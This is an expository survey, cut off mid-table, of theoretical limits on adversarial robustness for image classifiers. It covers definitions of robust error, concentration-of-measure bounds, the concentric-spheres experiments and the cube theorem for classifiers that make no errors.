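# Limits on adversarial robustness: can a classifier be provably robust to small perturbations in high dimensions?

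## What does it mean for a classifier to be robust to small perturbations?

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in use are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters until it labels a large set of example pictures correctly, and the trained network is often highly accurate on new pictures of the same kind. Adversarial robustness is a stricter requirement than accuracy, because the classifier must still give the right label when somebody deliberately makes a small change to the picture. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to build such classifiers, and since 2018 some have tried to prove that doing so is impossible for certain kinds of data.

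The problem became famous with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They took pictures that AlexNet, an image network from 2012, labelled correctly, and for every picture they tried, they found a very small change to the pixels that made the network answer "ostrich". Over 64 pictures the average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who worked in computer security, found the same weakness in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but was posted online in 2017. They made a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7, although the altered digit hardly resembled a 7, and they got malicious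 PDF files past a linear malware detector almost every time by adding five to ten keywords. Attacks on linear spam filters are older still, as the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) recounts.

### Distances and budgets

An input to a classifier is a list of d numbers. A 32×32 colour image has three values per pixel, so d = 3,072, and if each value lies between 0 and 1, the image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube. The data distribution gives the probability that an input falls in any given part of the cube. A classifier f assigns one of K labels to each point, which divides the cube into K regions. The true label of a point x is c(x), which for a photograph is roughly the label a careful person would give it. The ordinary error of f is the probability that f(x) ≠ c(x) for a random x from the data distribution.

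The adversary may replace x with a nearby point x′, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed. Researchers mostly measure the change in one of three ways:

- The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change (square the change to each coordinate, add up, take the root).
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one coordinate. An ℓ∞ budget therefore lets the adversary alter every coordinate at once, each by up to ε.
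- The ℓ0 distance is the number of coordinates changed, however large the changes.

None of these distances measures what people notice. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of an ox that a network labels "traffic light" after an ℓ∞ perturbation. That perturbation visibly spoils the smooth sky, while an ℓ0 perturbation of the same photograph is hard to see against the grass. The ℓ∞ distance does have one natural reference size, the precision of the image file. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that an 8-bit image file discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so it makes no sense for a classifier to react to smaller changes. In the paper's best-known picture, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019),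 a network labels a panda "gibbon" after an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.007, about the smallest step the file format can record.

The ℓ2 diameter of the cube, the distance between opposite corners, is √d, or about 55 for a 32×32 colour image. Two points drawn uniformly from the cube are about 23 apart. A common ℓ2 test budget for such images is 0.5, less than one hundredth of the diameter. An adversary who spreads it evenly moves each coordinate by about 0.009, a little over two brightness steps. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight brightness steps. An adversary who changes every coordinate by that much moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget allows a change of 0.5 to a single coordinate, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

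The meaning of an ℓ2 budget ε also depends on the dimension d. For a 224×224 colour image, d is 150,528 and the diameter of the input space is √d, or about 388, so a budget of 0.5 spread evenly over all pixel values changes each by about a third of one brightness step. To keep the change per pixel constant as d grows, ε has to grow in proportion to √d, which is why Shafahi and colleagues treat ℓ2 budgets of that order as reasonable. In a theorem, a "small" perturbation can therefore be small relative to √d or small in absolute terms, and these are very different claims.

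High dimension also matters more directly, because small changes to many coordinates can add up to a large one. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. If the average weight has magnitude m and the adversary moves each of the d coordinates by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by εmd. For a 32×32 colour image and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. If the signs are random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is εm√d, or about 1.7m. Goodfellow and colleagues favour this linear explanation for adversarial examples in general, since they think neural networks behave largely linearly. Even if it is incomplete, it explains why robustness to random noise is a poor guide to robustness against an adversary. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and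 colleagues brought one small network to 100% error with distortions that averaged 0.065 per pixel. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, more than four times as strong, produced 4.3% error.

The quantity of interest is therefore a worst case around each input, averaged over inputs. Robust error (also called adversarial risk) is

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr_{x}\big[\text{there is an } x' \text{ within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ at which } f \text{ is wrong}\big],$$

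and robust accuracy is one minus this. The adversary may leave x alone, so an input that f already gets wrong counts towards robust error. The formula requires only that a bad x′ exists, and an actual attacker might need an impractical amount of computation to find it. It also counts any wrong label. The ostrich attack was a targeted one, with the wrong label chosen in advance, and so was the attack with which Higham (2023), in *Can We Rely on AI?*, turned a golden retriever into a "cabbage butterfly".

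### Wrong by which label?

The formula leaves "wrong" undefined, and the literature has filled the gap in different ways. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what one compares with the new prediction f(x′):

- Prediction change: x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ f(x). True labels play no part.
- Error region: x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the classifier is wrong about the perturbed input itself.
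- Corrupted instance: x′ is adversarial if f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the classifier fails to recover the label of the original.

A simple example shows how the three definitions can disagree. Suppose the input is a single number, uniform between 0 and 1, with true label "high" from 0.5 upwards and "low" below. A slightly faulty classifier puts the cut at 0.6, so it is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6. The perturbation budget is 0.05. Moving x = 0.62 to 0.59 produces an adversarial example under all three definitions, because the prediction flips from "high" to "low" and both numbers are truly high. Moving x = 0.48 to 0.52 produces one only under the error-region definition. The classifier labels 0.52 "low" when it is truly high, but the prediction has not changed, and "low" was the right label for 0.48.

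The robust errors of three classifiers on this problem are as follows.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Cut at 0.5 (always right) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Always answers "low" | 50% | 0% | 55% | 50% |

The middle row causes the most confusion. A classifier that is right everywhere has no errors for the adversary to reach, so its error-region robust error is zero at every budget. Under the other two definitions, it is vulnerable at any input within ε of the true border between the classes. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because an adversary who changes 0.49 to 0.51 has produced a number that really is high, so a classifier that labels it high has made no mistake. The corrupted-instance definition suits cases where the goal is to label the original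 input but the classifier receives only a tampered copy.

According to Diochnos and colleagues, the three definitions coincide when the classifier is right on the unperturbed input and no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. Both conditions hold in the toy problem if the inputs come only from below 0.3 and above 0.7 and the budget is 0.15, because the classifier with its cut at 0.6 is right on every input that occurs and no permitted move crosses 0.5. All three definitions then pick out exactly the inputs between 0.70 and 0.75, which are one in twelve. Photographs under the usual test budgets are similar, since changing each pixel by a few brightness steps does not turn a dog into a butterfly. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, conclude that the three definitions are nearly equivalent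 in practice for accurate classifiers and small perturbations.

Theorems, however, often cover budgets and data for which nobody has checked that the true label stays the same. Diochnos and colleagues worked through a case where the choice of definition changes the answer a great deal. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the truth and the classifier each have a list of bits and answer yes only when all the bits on it are 1. Suppose the true list holds five bits and the classifier has learned a list of twenty that includes those five. The classifier errs on about 3% of inputs. To change its prediction, the adversary must usually set all twenty listed bits to 1, which takes about ten flips on average. To reach an input that the classifier gets wrong, the adversary nearly always needs only to set the five bits on the true list to 1, which takes about two and a half flips on average. The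 prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions therefore make this classifier look four times as robust as the error-region definition does.

Comparing two theorems therefore requires checking which definition each one uses. Some proofs use concentration of measure (the property that nearly all probability lies close to every set of probability at least one half) to show that most inputs lie near the error set, the set of all inputs a classifier gets wrong. These proofs need the error set to be non-empty, so they don't apply to a perfect classifier. Shafahi and colleagues instead draw x from a class and call x′ adversarial if the classifier does not assign it to that class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues classify this as a prediction-change definition, but it compares the prediction for x′ with the true class of x, which makes it a corrupted-instance definition, and it can apply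 to a classifier that makes no errors.

### Why accuracy has to come in

The bottom row of the table is a classifier that ignores its input. No perturbation changes its prediction, so it is perfectly robust under the prediction-change definition. But it always gives the same label, so with ten equally common classes it is wrong nine times in ten. This classifier is a counterexample to any claim that every classifier has nearby inputs with different predictions. Any true limit on robustness must therefore involve accuracy, either as an assumption or in its conclusion.

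Shafahi and colleagues take the second approach. They pick a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, and they prove a lower bound on the probability that a random input from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within the budget. The result holds trivially for a constant classifier, which misclassifies every input from the classes it never predicts. The theorem does not apply to the class it always predicts, because that class takes up the whole cube. The error-region and corrupted-instance versions of robust error also prevent a constant classifier from counting as robust merely because its output never changes, since each is at least as large as the ordinary error.

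### Five separate questions

"Can a classifier be robust?" runs together several questions that can have different answers on the same data:

- Does a robust and accurate classifier exist, as a mathematical function, whether or not anybody could find it?
- Can a learning procedure identify one from N training examples?
- Can it do so in a feasible amount of computing time?
- Can anybody certify the robustness, that is, prove for a particular input that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the prediction?
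- Do the classifiers that people train today have the property?

If no such classifier exists for some distribution and budget, the other questions about them are settled, but very little follows if one does exist. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out early on that a network with a hidden layer and enough units can approximate any reasonable function, including a robust one, but that this does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, likewise distinguishes what a network can represent, what optimization finds and what generalizes from a finite sample to new data.

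The results of attacks on existing classifiers are also easy to over-interpret. A defence that withstands every current attack may still fail against a later one. Shafahi and colleagues list a group of defences from a single 2018 conference that other researchers broke almost immediately, and five years later Higham still found no guaranteed safeguard. A certificate would prove robustness for the inputs it covers, but a failed attack does not. Even if attacks succeeded against every network trained so far, a robust classifier could still exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that, across many network designs, adversarial examples became easier to construct as they raised the resolution of the same images, but they leave open whether this is due to the geometry of the data or to the networks.

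### Adversarial training

Most attempts to make trained networks more robust start from adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's loss, the numerical penalty for a bad prediction. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

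$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The perturbed input keeps the original label y, so the method is designed for robustness in the corrupted-instance sense. It relies on the perturbation budget being too small to change the true label.

The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so practical methods approximate it. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training set, mainly to improve ordinary accuracy, but each example required a slow numerical search. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of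 the attacked images. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked digits reduced the error rate under the same attack to 17.9%. Training on random perturbations of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

The 17.9% is the robust error only against an adversary who takes that one step. The worst-case error within the budget can be higher, and Shafahi and colleagues recount that attacks taking several smaller steps soon defeated networks trained this way. Later versions of adversarial training use multi-step attacks to produce the training examples, which takes correspondingly more computation.

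## Why does a small error rate put most inputs near an error?

Several results from 2018 suggest that classifiers are vulnerable to small perturbations because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, rather than a fault that adversarial training could remove. In many such spaces, any set that holds even a small share of the probability is close to almost every point. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, those errors form such a set, so most of the inputs it classifies correctly are near an error, regardless of how it was designed or trained.

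### How fast a set expands

The ε-expansion of a set A, written A_ε, consists of every point within distance ε of A. If E is the error set, E_ε contains exactly the inputs that an adversary with budget ε can turn into errors. Write μ(A) for the probability that a random input falls in A. Then μ(E) is the ordinary error and μ(E_ε) is the robust error under the error-region definition. Finding how small μ(E_ε) can be for a given μ(E) is a purely geometric problem.

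The answer depends on the shape of E. In the plane, a disc has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area, so a thin border around a disc adds less area than the same border around any other shape of that size. An isoperimetric inequality is a lower bound of this type, giving the least that a set of a given size can grow. On the surface of a sphere the slowest-growing shape is the spherical cap, which is the part of the surface on one side of a flat cut. The mathematician Paul Lévy established this, and a cap whose cut passes through the centre is a half-sphere. Shafahi and colleagues use a known bound for that case. On a sphere of radius 1 in d-dimensional space, the ε-expansion of any set that covers at least half the surface covers at least this fraction of it:

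$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\Big).$$

The bound measures distance along the surface. The straight-line distance between two points is never longer, so the bound also holds for ℓ2 distance.

For d = 3,072, the dimension of a 32×32 colour image, and ε = 0.05, the exponent is about −3.84 and the bound comes to 98.7%. In three dimensions, the same expansion adds only a narrow band beyond the equator of a half-sphere, and the total is 52.5% of the surface. (The formula is loose in low dimensions and guarantees only about 37% there.)

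The difference arises because a point on the unit sphere has d coordinates whose squares add up to 1. By symmetry each square averages 1/d, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√d, which is about 0.018 when d = 3,072. One half-sphere contains the points whose first coordinate is negative. A typical point outside it has a first coordinate of about 0.018, so a move of 0.05 is nearly three times as far as it needs to cross over. About 99.7% of the sphere is in this half-sphere or within 0.05 of it, slightly more than the bound guarantees. Nearly all of the surface lies close to any cut through the centre, a property called concentration of measure on the sphere.

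The concentration function α(ε) measures how strong the effect is in a given space. It is the largest share of the probability that can stay outside the ε-expansion of a set that holds at least half:

$$\alpha(\varepsilon)=1-\inf\{\mu(A_\varepsilon):\mu(A)\ge 1/2\}.$$

On the sphere with d = 3,072, α(0.05) is at most 1.35%.

Gaussian space has a similar inequality, and it is easier to use because it covers sets of every size. In the standard Gaussian distribution, each of the d coordinates independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(a) be the probability that one such coordinate falls below a. The half-space of points whose first coordinate is below a has probability Φ(a), and its ε-expansion is the half-space below a + ε. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that no set grows more slowly than this:

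$$\text{if } \mu(A)=\Phi(a),\ \text{ then }\ \mu(A_\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \Phi(a+\varepsilon).$$

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) credits the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to Borell and to Sudakov and Tsirelson, who proved it in the 1970s.

For an error rate of 1%, a is −2.33. A budget of 2.33 therefore raises the robust error to at least 50%, and a budget of 4.65 raises it to at least 99%. These bounds are the same in every dimension, but distances between inputs grow with dimension, so the same budget becomes relatively smaller. For d = 3,072, two random points are about 78 apart, and a budget of 4.65 is only 6% of that distance.

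Suppose the pixel values of an image were independent and roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25, which real pixels are not. The common ℓ2 test budget of 0.5 would then be two standard deviations, and a classifier with 1% ordinary error would have at least 37% robust error. For a classifier that errs once in ten million inputs, the guaranteed minimum would be only about 0.07%. The argument is therefore much weaker for classifiers with very small error rates.

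### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for this effect in trained networks. They needed a problem in which they knew the data distribution exactly, so they used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Half of the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier must tell which sphere an input came from, and it only needs the input's length to do so.

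They trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, then tested it on 20 million new ones, ten million from each sphere, and found no errors. Next they attacked it by starting from a random point and taking up to 1,000 small steps in directions that raised the loss, moving the point back onto its own sphere after each step. Because the point stays on its sphere, its true class never changes, so a wrong answer there is an error under any definition. Without this correction, a move of 0.15 straight outwards from the inner sphere would reach radius 1.15, halfway to the other class, where even an ideal classifier may change its answer.

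The nearest error the attack found was, on average, an ℓ2 distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The true average distance to the nearest error may be smaller than 0.18, because the attack does not always find the nearest one.

Two-dimensional slices through the space help explain how errors can be rare but still nearby. The network's boundary ran almost exactly halfway between the two spheres on a slice in random directions. But on a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere. Such slices take up a vanishingly small part of a 500-dimensional space, so random test points practically never land near them.

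The effect weakened in lower dimensions. With the same training procedure and d = 100, the average distance levelled off at around 0.7. Below 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors, though that does not prove there were none.

### How error rate limits distance

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that covers every classifier for this problem. Let p be the accuracy on the inner sphere, at least one half, and let E be the set of points on it that the classifier gets wrong. The average distance from a random point of the inner sphere to E is then at most of order

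$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt d},$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Their proof is a sketch that rests on a Gaussian approximation, and it goes as follows. Of all error sets with a given probability, a spherical cap is the furthest from a random point on average, so it is enough to study caps. Let the cap consist of the points whose first coordinate exceeds some height h. In high dimensions a single coordinate is close to Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, so the cap has probability 1 − p when h = Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. An average point has a first coordinate near zero and must travel about h to reach the cap. "Of order" allows for a constant factor, but when Gilmer and colleagues sampled a million points and measured their distances to actual caps, the formula fitted closely without one.

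The values for spheres of radius 1 are as follows.

| Error rate | Φ⁻¹(accuracy) | Distance, d = 500 | Distance, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| One in ten million | 5.20 | 0.233 | 0.094 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.26 | 0.414 | 0.167 |

Every distance in the table is short compared with the distance between two random points on the sphere, which is about 1.41. The distances also grow very slowly as accuracy improves. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000, from 1% to one in ten million, slightly more than doubles the distance. On this problem, a classifier that makes any errors can exceed its current robustness bound only by making far fewer of them.

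The 0.18 measured using the attack is a little below the 0.23 that the formula allows at one error in ten million. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the comparison more systematically on 60 trained networks, covering three designs, five training set sizes and four random starts for each combination. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. At every stage of training where they could still estimate the error rate from a million samples, the average distance from an input to the nearest error was close to the largest possible for that error rate. A few networks slightly exceeded the limit, which they attributed to noise in the estimates. For this problem, the results are strong evidence against attributing the nearby errors to a particular network design or a badly shaped boundary.

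The same geometry puts nearly all errors, including those that turn up by chance, close to a correctly classified point. A classifier with 99% accuracy is correct on almost the whole sphere, and the set of correctly classified points expands just as the error set does. By the Gaussian approximation with d = 500, about 97% of the errors lie within 0.05 of that set. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples on the sphere are not a special class of input and have no shared mark of tampering that a detector could look for.

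They were more cautious about real data. For handwritten digits, they constructed a set that contains 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the set is 6.59. An ordinary network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so error rate alone doesn't explain that network's weakness. Zhao, who restates the sphere bound, similarly concludes that it is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real data may lie closer to a structured surface than to a uniform sphere.

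### A network that reached zero error

One of the three designs was simple enough for Gilmer and colleagues to work out exactly where it errs. This "quadratic network" has a single hidden layer whose units square their inputs. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,x_i^2$$

and answers "outer" when the total exceeds 1. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, and it is right everywhere on both spheres exactly when every coefficient w_i lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. To see why, consider the point where the i-th axis meets the inner sphere. All other coordinates are zero there, so the total is w_i, and the network errs if w_i is above 1. Where the same axis meets the outer sphere the total is 1.69w_i, and the network errs if that is below 1.

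When the quadratic network was trained on 50 million points, all 500 of its coefficients fell in the permitted range, so it had no errors and therefore no adversarial examples on the spheres. When it was trained on one million points, most of its coefficients were out of range, though it again made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. The paper's text gives 325 of 500 coefficients out of range and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while a caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. At either error rate, a random test would almost certainly miss the errors, but an attack finds them easily.

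A network can have this many wrong coefficients and still be right almost always, because its output on a random input depends on roughly their average. On the inner sphere each x_i² is around 1/500, so the weighted sum of the x_i² is close to the average coefficient. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half the coefficients are 1.1 and half are 0.5, all out of range. Their average is 0.8, so the network correctly answers "inner" for typical points of the inner sphere. An adversary can shift squared length from the coordinates with coefficient 0.5 to those with coefficient 1.1. When the coordinates with coefficient 1.1 hold five sixths of the squared length instead of half, the sum reaches 1, and any further shift changes the answer. This takes a move of length about 0.36. With 500 coordinates, a random input almost never has such an uneven split.

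For similar reasons, a classifier can be extremely accurate without using much of its input. Gilmer and colleagues estimate that with d = 2,000, a model of this type can leave 62% of the coordinates unused and still err only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. An adversary can then alter those coordinates without affecting the model's output.

In another experiment, the quadratic network started from a perfect solution, with all its coefficients in range, and was then trained further in the ordinary way. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Ordinary training aims to reduce the average loss, and errors this rare barely affect that average.

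### The general theorem

The arguments for the sphere and for Gaussian space both depend on knowing which shape expands most slowly, which is unknown for most distributions. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that an upper bound on the concentration function α is enough. If the ordinary error μ(E) is larger than α(ε₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within ε₁ of an error, and at least 1 − α(ε₂) lie within ε₁ + ε₂ for any additional distance ε₂.

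The concentration function describes only sets that hold at least half of the probability, and an error set is usually much smaller. The proof gets around this by looking at the inputs that are far from every error:

1. Suppose the first part is false, so that the ε₁-expansion of E has probability at most one half. Let S be everything outside that expansion. Then S has probability at least one half.
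2. By the definition of α, the ε₁-expansion of S has probability at least 1 − α(ε₁). Since μ(E) is larger than α(ε₁), this is more than 1 − μ(E).
3. The expansion of S and the set E now have probabilities that add up to more than 1, so they must overlap. Some error x therefore lies within ε₁ of a point y in S.
4. But S contains only points that are further than ε₁ from every error. This is a contradiction, so the ε₁-expansion of E has probability above one half.
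5. The definition of α now applies to that expansion directly. Expanding it by a further ε₂ covers at least 1 − α(ε₂) of the space, and by the triangle inequality every point it covers is within ε₁ + ε₂ of an error.

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 1.4% on the sphere with d = 3,072, where α(0.05) is at most 1.35%. By the theorem, more than half of all inputs are within 0.05 of an error, and at least 98.65% are within 0.10. A direct calculation with spherical caps gives about 72% and 99.96%. The theorem is somewhat weaker than the exact inequality on the sphere, but it also applies where no exact inequality is known. The proof doesn't depend on E consisting of errors, so it also applies to any other set of inputs that an adversary would like to reach.

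Many standard distributions concentrate at the same rate as the sphere. Mathematicians call a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension d, a normal Lévy family if there are constants C₁ and C₂, the same for every d, with

$$\alpha(\varepsilon)\ \le\ C_1\exp(-C_2\,d\,\varepsilon^2).$$

Substituting this into the theorem shows that the robust error reaches 1 − γ at any budget above

$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(C_1/\mu(E))}+\sqrt{\ln(C_1/\gamma)}}{\sqrt{C_2\,d}}.$$

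For a fixed error rate and a fixed γ, this shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Mahloujifar and colleagues' list of normal Lévy families includes the sphere, the Gaussian distribution, the solid ball and the cube, rescaled where necessary so that typical distances do not grow with d. It also includes less familiar spaces, such as the set of all rotations of d-dimensional space. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that natural spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not. But their examples are all highly symmetric or built from independent coordinates, so the list is weak evidence about photographs. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) uses a different tool, a transportation-cost inequality, to extend the sphere result to another broad set of distributions. It concludes that no classifier on those distributions can resist even perturbations comparable to the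 natural noise in the problem.

Some papers state the critical budget as of order 1/√d and others as of order √d, mostly because they measure distance in different units. On a sphere of radius 1, typical distances stay the same as d grows, and the budget is of order 1/√d. If distance is instead the number of changed coordinates, typical distances grow in proportion to d, and the budget is of order √d. In both cases, the budget is of order 1/√d as a fraction of the distance between two typical inputs.

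A classifier that makes errors can keep most inputs far from them only if its error rate is exponentially small in the dimension. On the unit sphere with d = 3,072, for example, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁶⁰ for the average distance to the nearest error to be 0.5, which is about a third of the distance between two random points.

### Changing a limited number of coordinates

Product distributions, in which the coordinates are independent of one another, are among the most useful examples. Each coordinate may have any distribution at all, and the natural distance is the ℓ0 distance (or Hamming distance, as computer scientists usually call it for strings). Mahloujifar and colleagues use a bound by the mathematician Michel Talagrand. If E has probability μ(E), then for a budget of ε coordinates,

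$$\mu(E_\varepsilon)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\exp(-\varepsilon^2/d)}{\mu(E)}.$$

The robust error therefore reaches 1 − γ when ε = √(d · ln(1/(γμ(E)))), which is of order √d. With d = 3,072 and an ordinary error of 1%, an adversary who may change 169 coordinates (5.5%) can turn at least 99% of inputs into errors.

The average number of changes has an even shorter proof, from a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality. Suppose that a function of d independent coordinates changes by at most 1 whenever one coordinate changes. The inequality states that the function falls t or more below its mean with probability at most exp(−2t²/d). Let the function be the number of coordinates one must change to reach E, and let t be its mean. The function is zero exactly when the input is already an error, which happens with probability μ(E) and puts it t below its mean. So μ(E) ≤ exp(−2t²/d), and rearranging gives

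$$t\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\mu(E)}}.$$

For the same example this is about 84 coordinates, or 2.7%.

The figures are sharper for uniformly random bits, because the slowest-growing sets are known exactly to be Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at most a certain number of 1s. The number of 1s in a random string has a standard deviation of √d/2, so a ball containing 1% of all strings ends about 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16√d flips, below the average number of 1s. Diochnos and colleagues calculate that about 1.17√d flips raise an error of 1% to a robust error of 50%, and about 2.34√d raise it to 99%. For d = 3,072, these are 65 and 130 flips.

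These results set no limit on how far each chosen coordinate may move, so a changed pixel may go from black to white. They also assume that the coordinates are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values.

The theorems so far show only that a nearby error exists. For product distributions under Hamming distance, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that an adversary can also find one in polynomial time. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later proved optimal bounds. The algorithm must be able to draw random inputs and check whether a given input is an error. So for these distributions, a defender cannot rely on nearby errors being too hard to find.

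### Classifiers with no errors

Every argument above expands an error set with positive probability, so none of them applies to a classifier that makes no errors.

A provably robust classifier exists for the concentric spheres. The two classes are perfectly separable, as *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) points out. The rule "answer 'outer' when the length exceeds 1.15" never errs on either sphere, and no ℓ2 change shorter than 0.15 alters its answer. But for any classifier that errs on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is about 0.10 or less.

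*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a robust classifier for this problem from training points, without a rule written in advance. It links every pair of points closer together than a threshold slightly above √2. In high dimensions, nearly all pairs on the inner sphere are about √2 apart and become linked, while pairs on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart and do not. The classifier assigns a new input to a class by checking whether it links to the inner group, and a small perturbation does not change its links.

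So concentration of measure doesn't rule out a robust classifier for a problem that some classifier solves perfectly. A proof that even a perfect classifier is vulnerable has to use the corrupted-instance definition and expand the region the classifier assigns to the other classes.

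## Can a classifier that makes no errors still be vulnerable everywhere?

One example is the task of telling dark images from light ones. Each input is a 32×32 colour image whose 3,072 values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and its true label is "dark" if the values average less than one half. A program that adds up the values labels every image correctly. But the average of so many random values is almost always close to one half, and for a typical dark image it is about 0.496. An adversary who can move an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5 can raise every value by about 0.009, which turns about 92% of the dark images light.

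Under the corrupted-instance definition, this classifier is vulnerable at nearly every input, even though it has no error set to expand. The region of light images, which fills half of the cube, expands instead. Since 2018, researchers have used this idea to prove robustness limits for every classifier on certain kinds of data, including those that make no errors.

### Classes spread over the cube

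The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues depends on how thinly a class is spread. Let U be the class's peak density, on a scale where the uniform distribution has density 1 everywhere. Suppose a classifier labels every point of the cube (one that may abstain escapes the argument) and assigns the class a region R that fills at most half of the volume. The proof then has three steps:

1. The points outside R fill at least half of the cube, so their ε-expansion fills all of it except a small share δ.
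2. A member of the class is safe only if it lies in R and is further than ε from every point outside R. The safe points therefore have volume at most δ.
3. The density of the class never exceeds U, so at most a fraction Uδ of its members are safe.

To find δ, one needs an isoperimetric inequality for the cube. No single shape expands most slowly there, because the best shape depends on its volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues therefore derive a bound from the Gaussian inequality. If z is a standard Gaussian vector, applying Φ to each of its coordinates produces a uniform random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so two points that are √(2π)·ε apart in Gaussian space end up at most ε apart in the cube. It follows that

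$$\text{if } \mathrm{vol}(A)=\Phi(a),\ \text{ then }\ \mathrm{vol}(A_\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(a+\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\big).$$

For a set that fills at least half of the cube, a standard estimate of the Gaussian tail gives δ ≤ exp(−πε²)/(2πε). A random member of the class is therefore misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{\exp(-\pi\varepsilon^2)}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

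The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this is a slip and that the proof gives π. The stronger version, with 2π, is false. At ε = 2 it would limit the safe volume to about 10⁻¹² of the cube, but dark images further than 2 from any light one fill about 2×10⁻¹² of it.

With U = 1, the corrected formula gives about 85% at ε = 0.5 and 99% at ε = 1. But U = 1 means the class covers the whole cube evenly, so a classifier that assigns it half of the cube already misclassifies half of its members. Most of the 85% is therefore ordinary error. A classifier makes no errors on a class only if the whole class fits inside R. If R fills a share v of the cube, U must then be at least 1/v. Shafahi and colleagues also give a sharper form of the bound that accounts for v. The table applies it to a class that fills its region evenly and that the classifier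 always labels correctly.

| Share of the cube (v) | U | Vulnerable at ε = 8/255 | Vulnerable at ε = 0.5 | Vulnerable at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | at least 6% | at least 79% | at least 98.8% |
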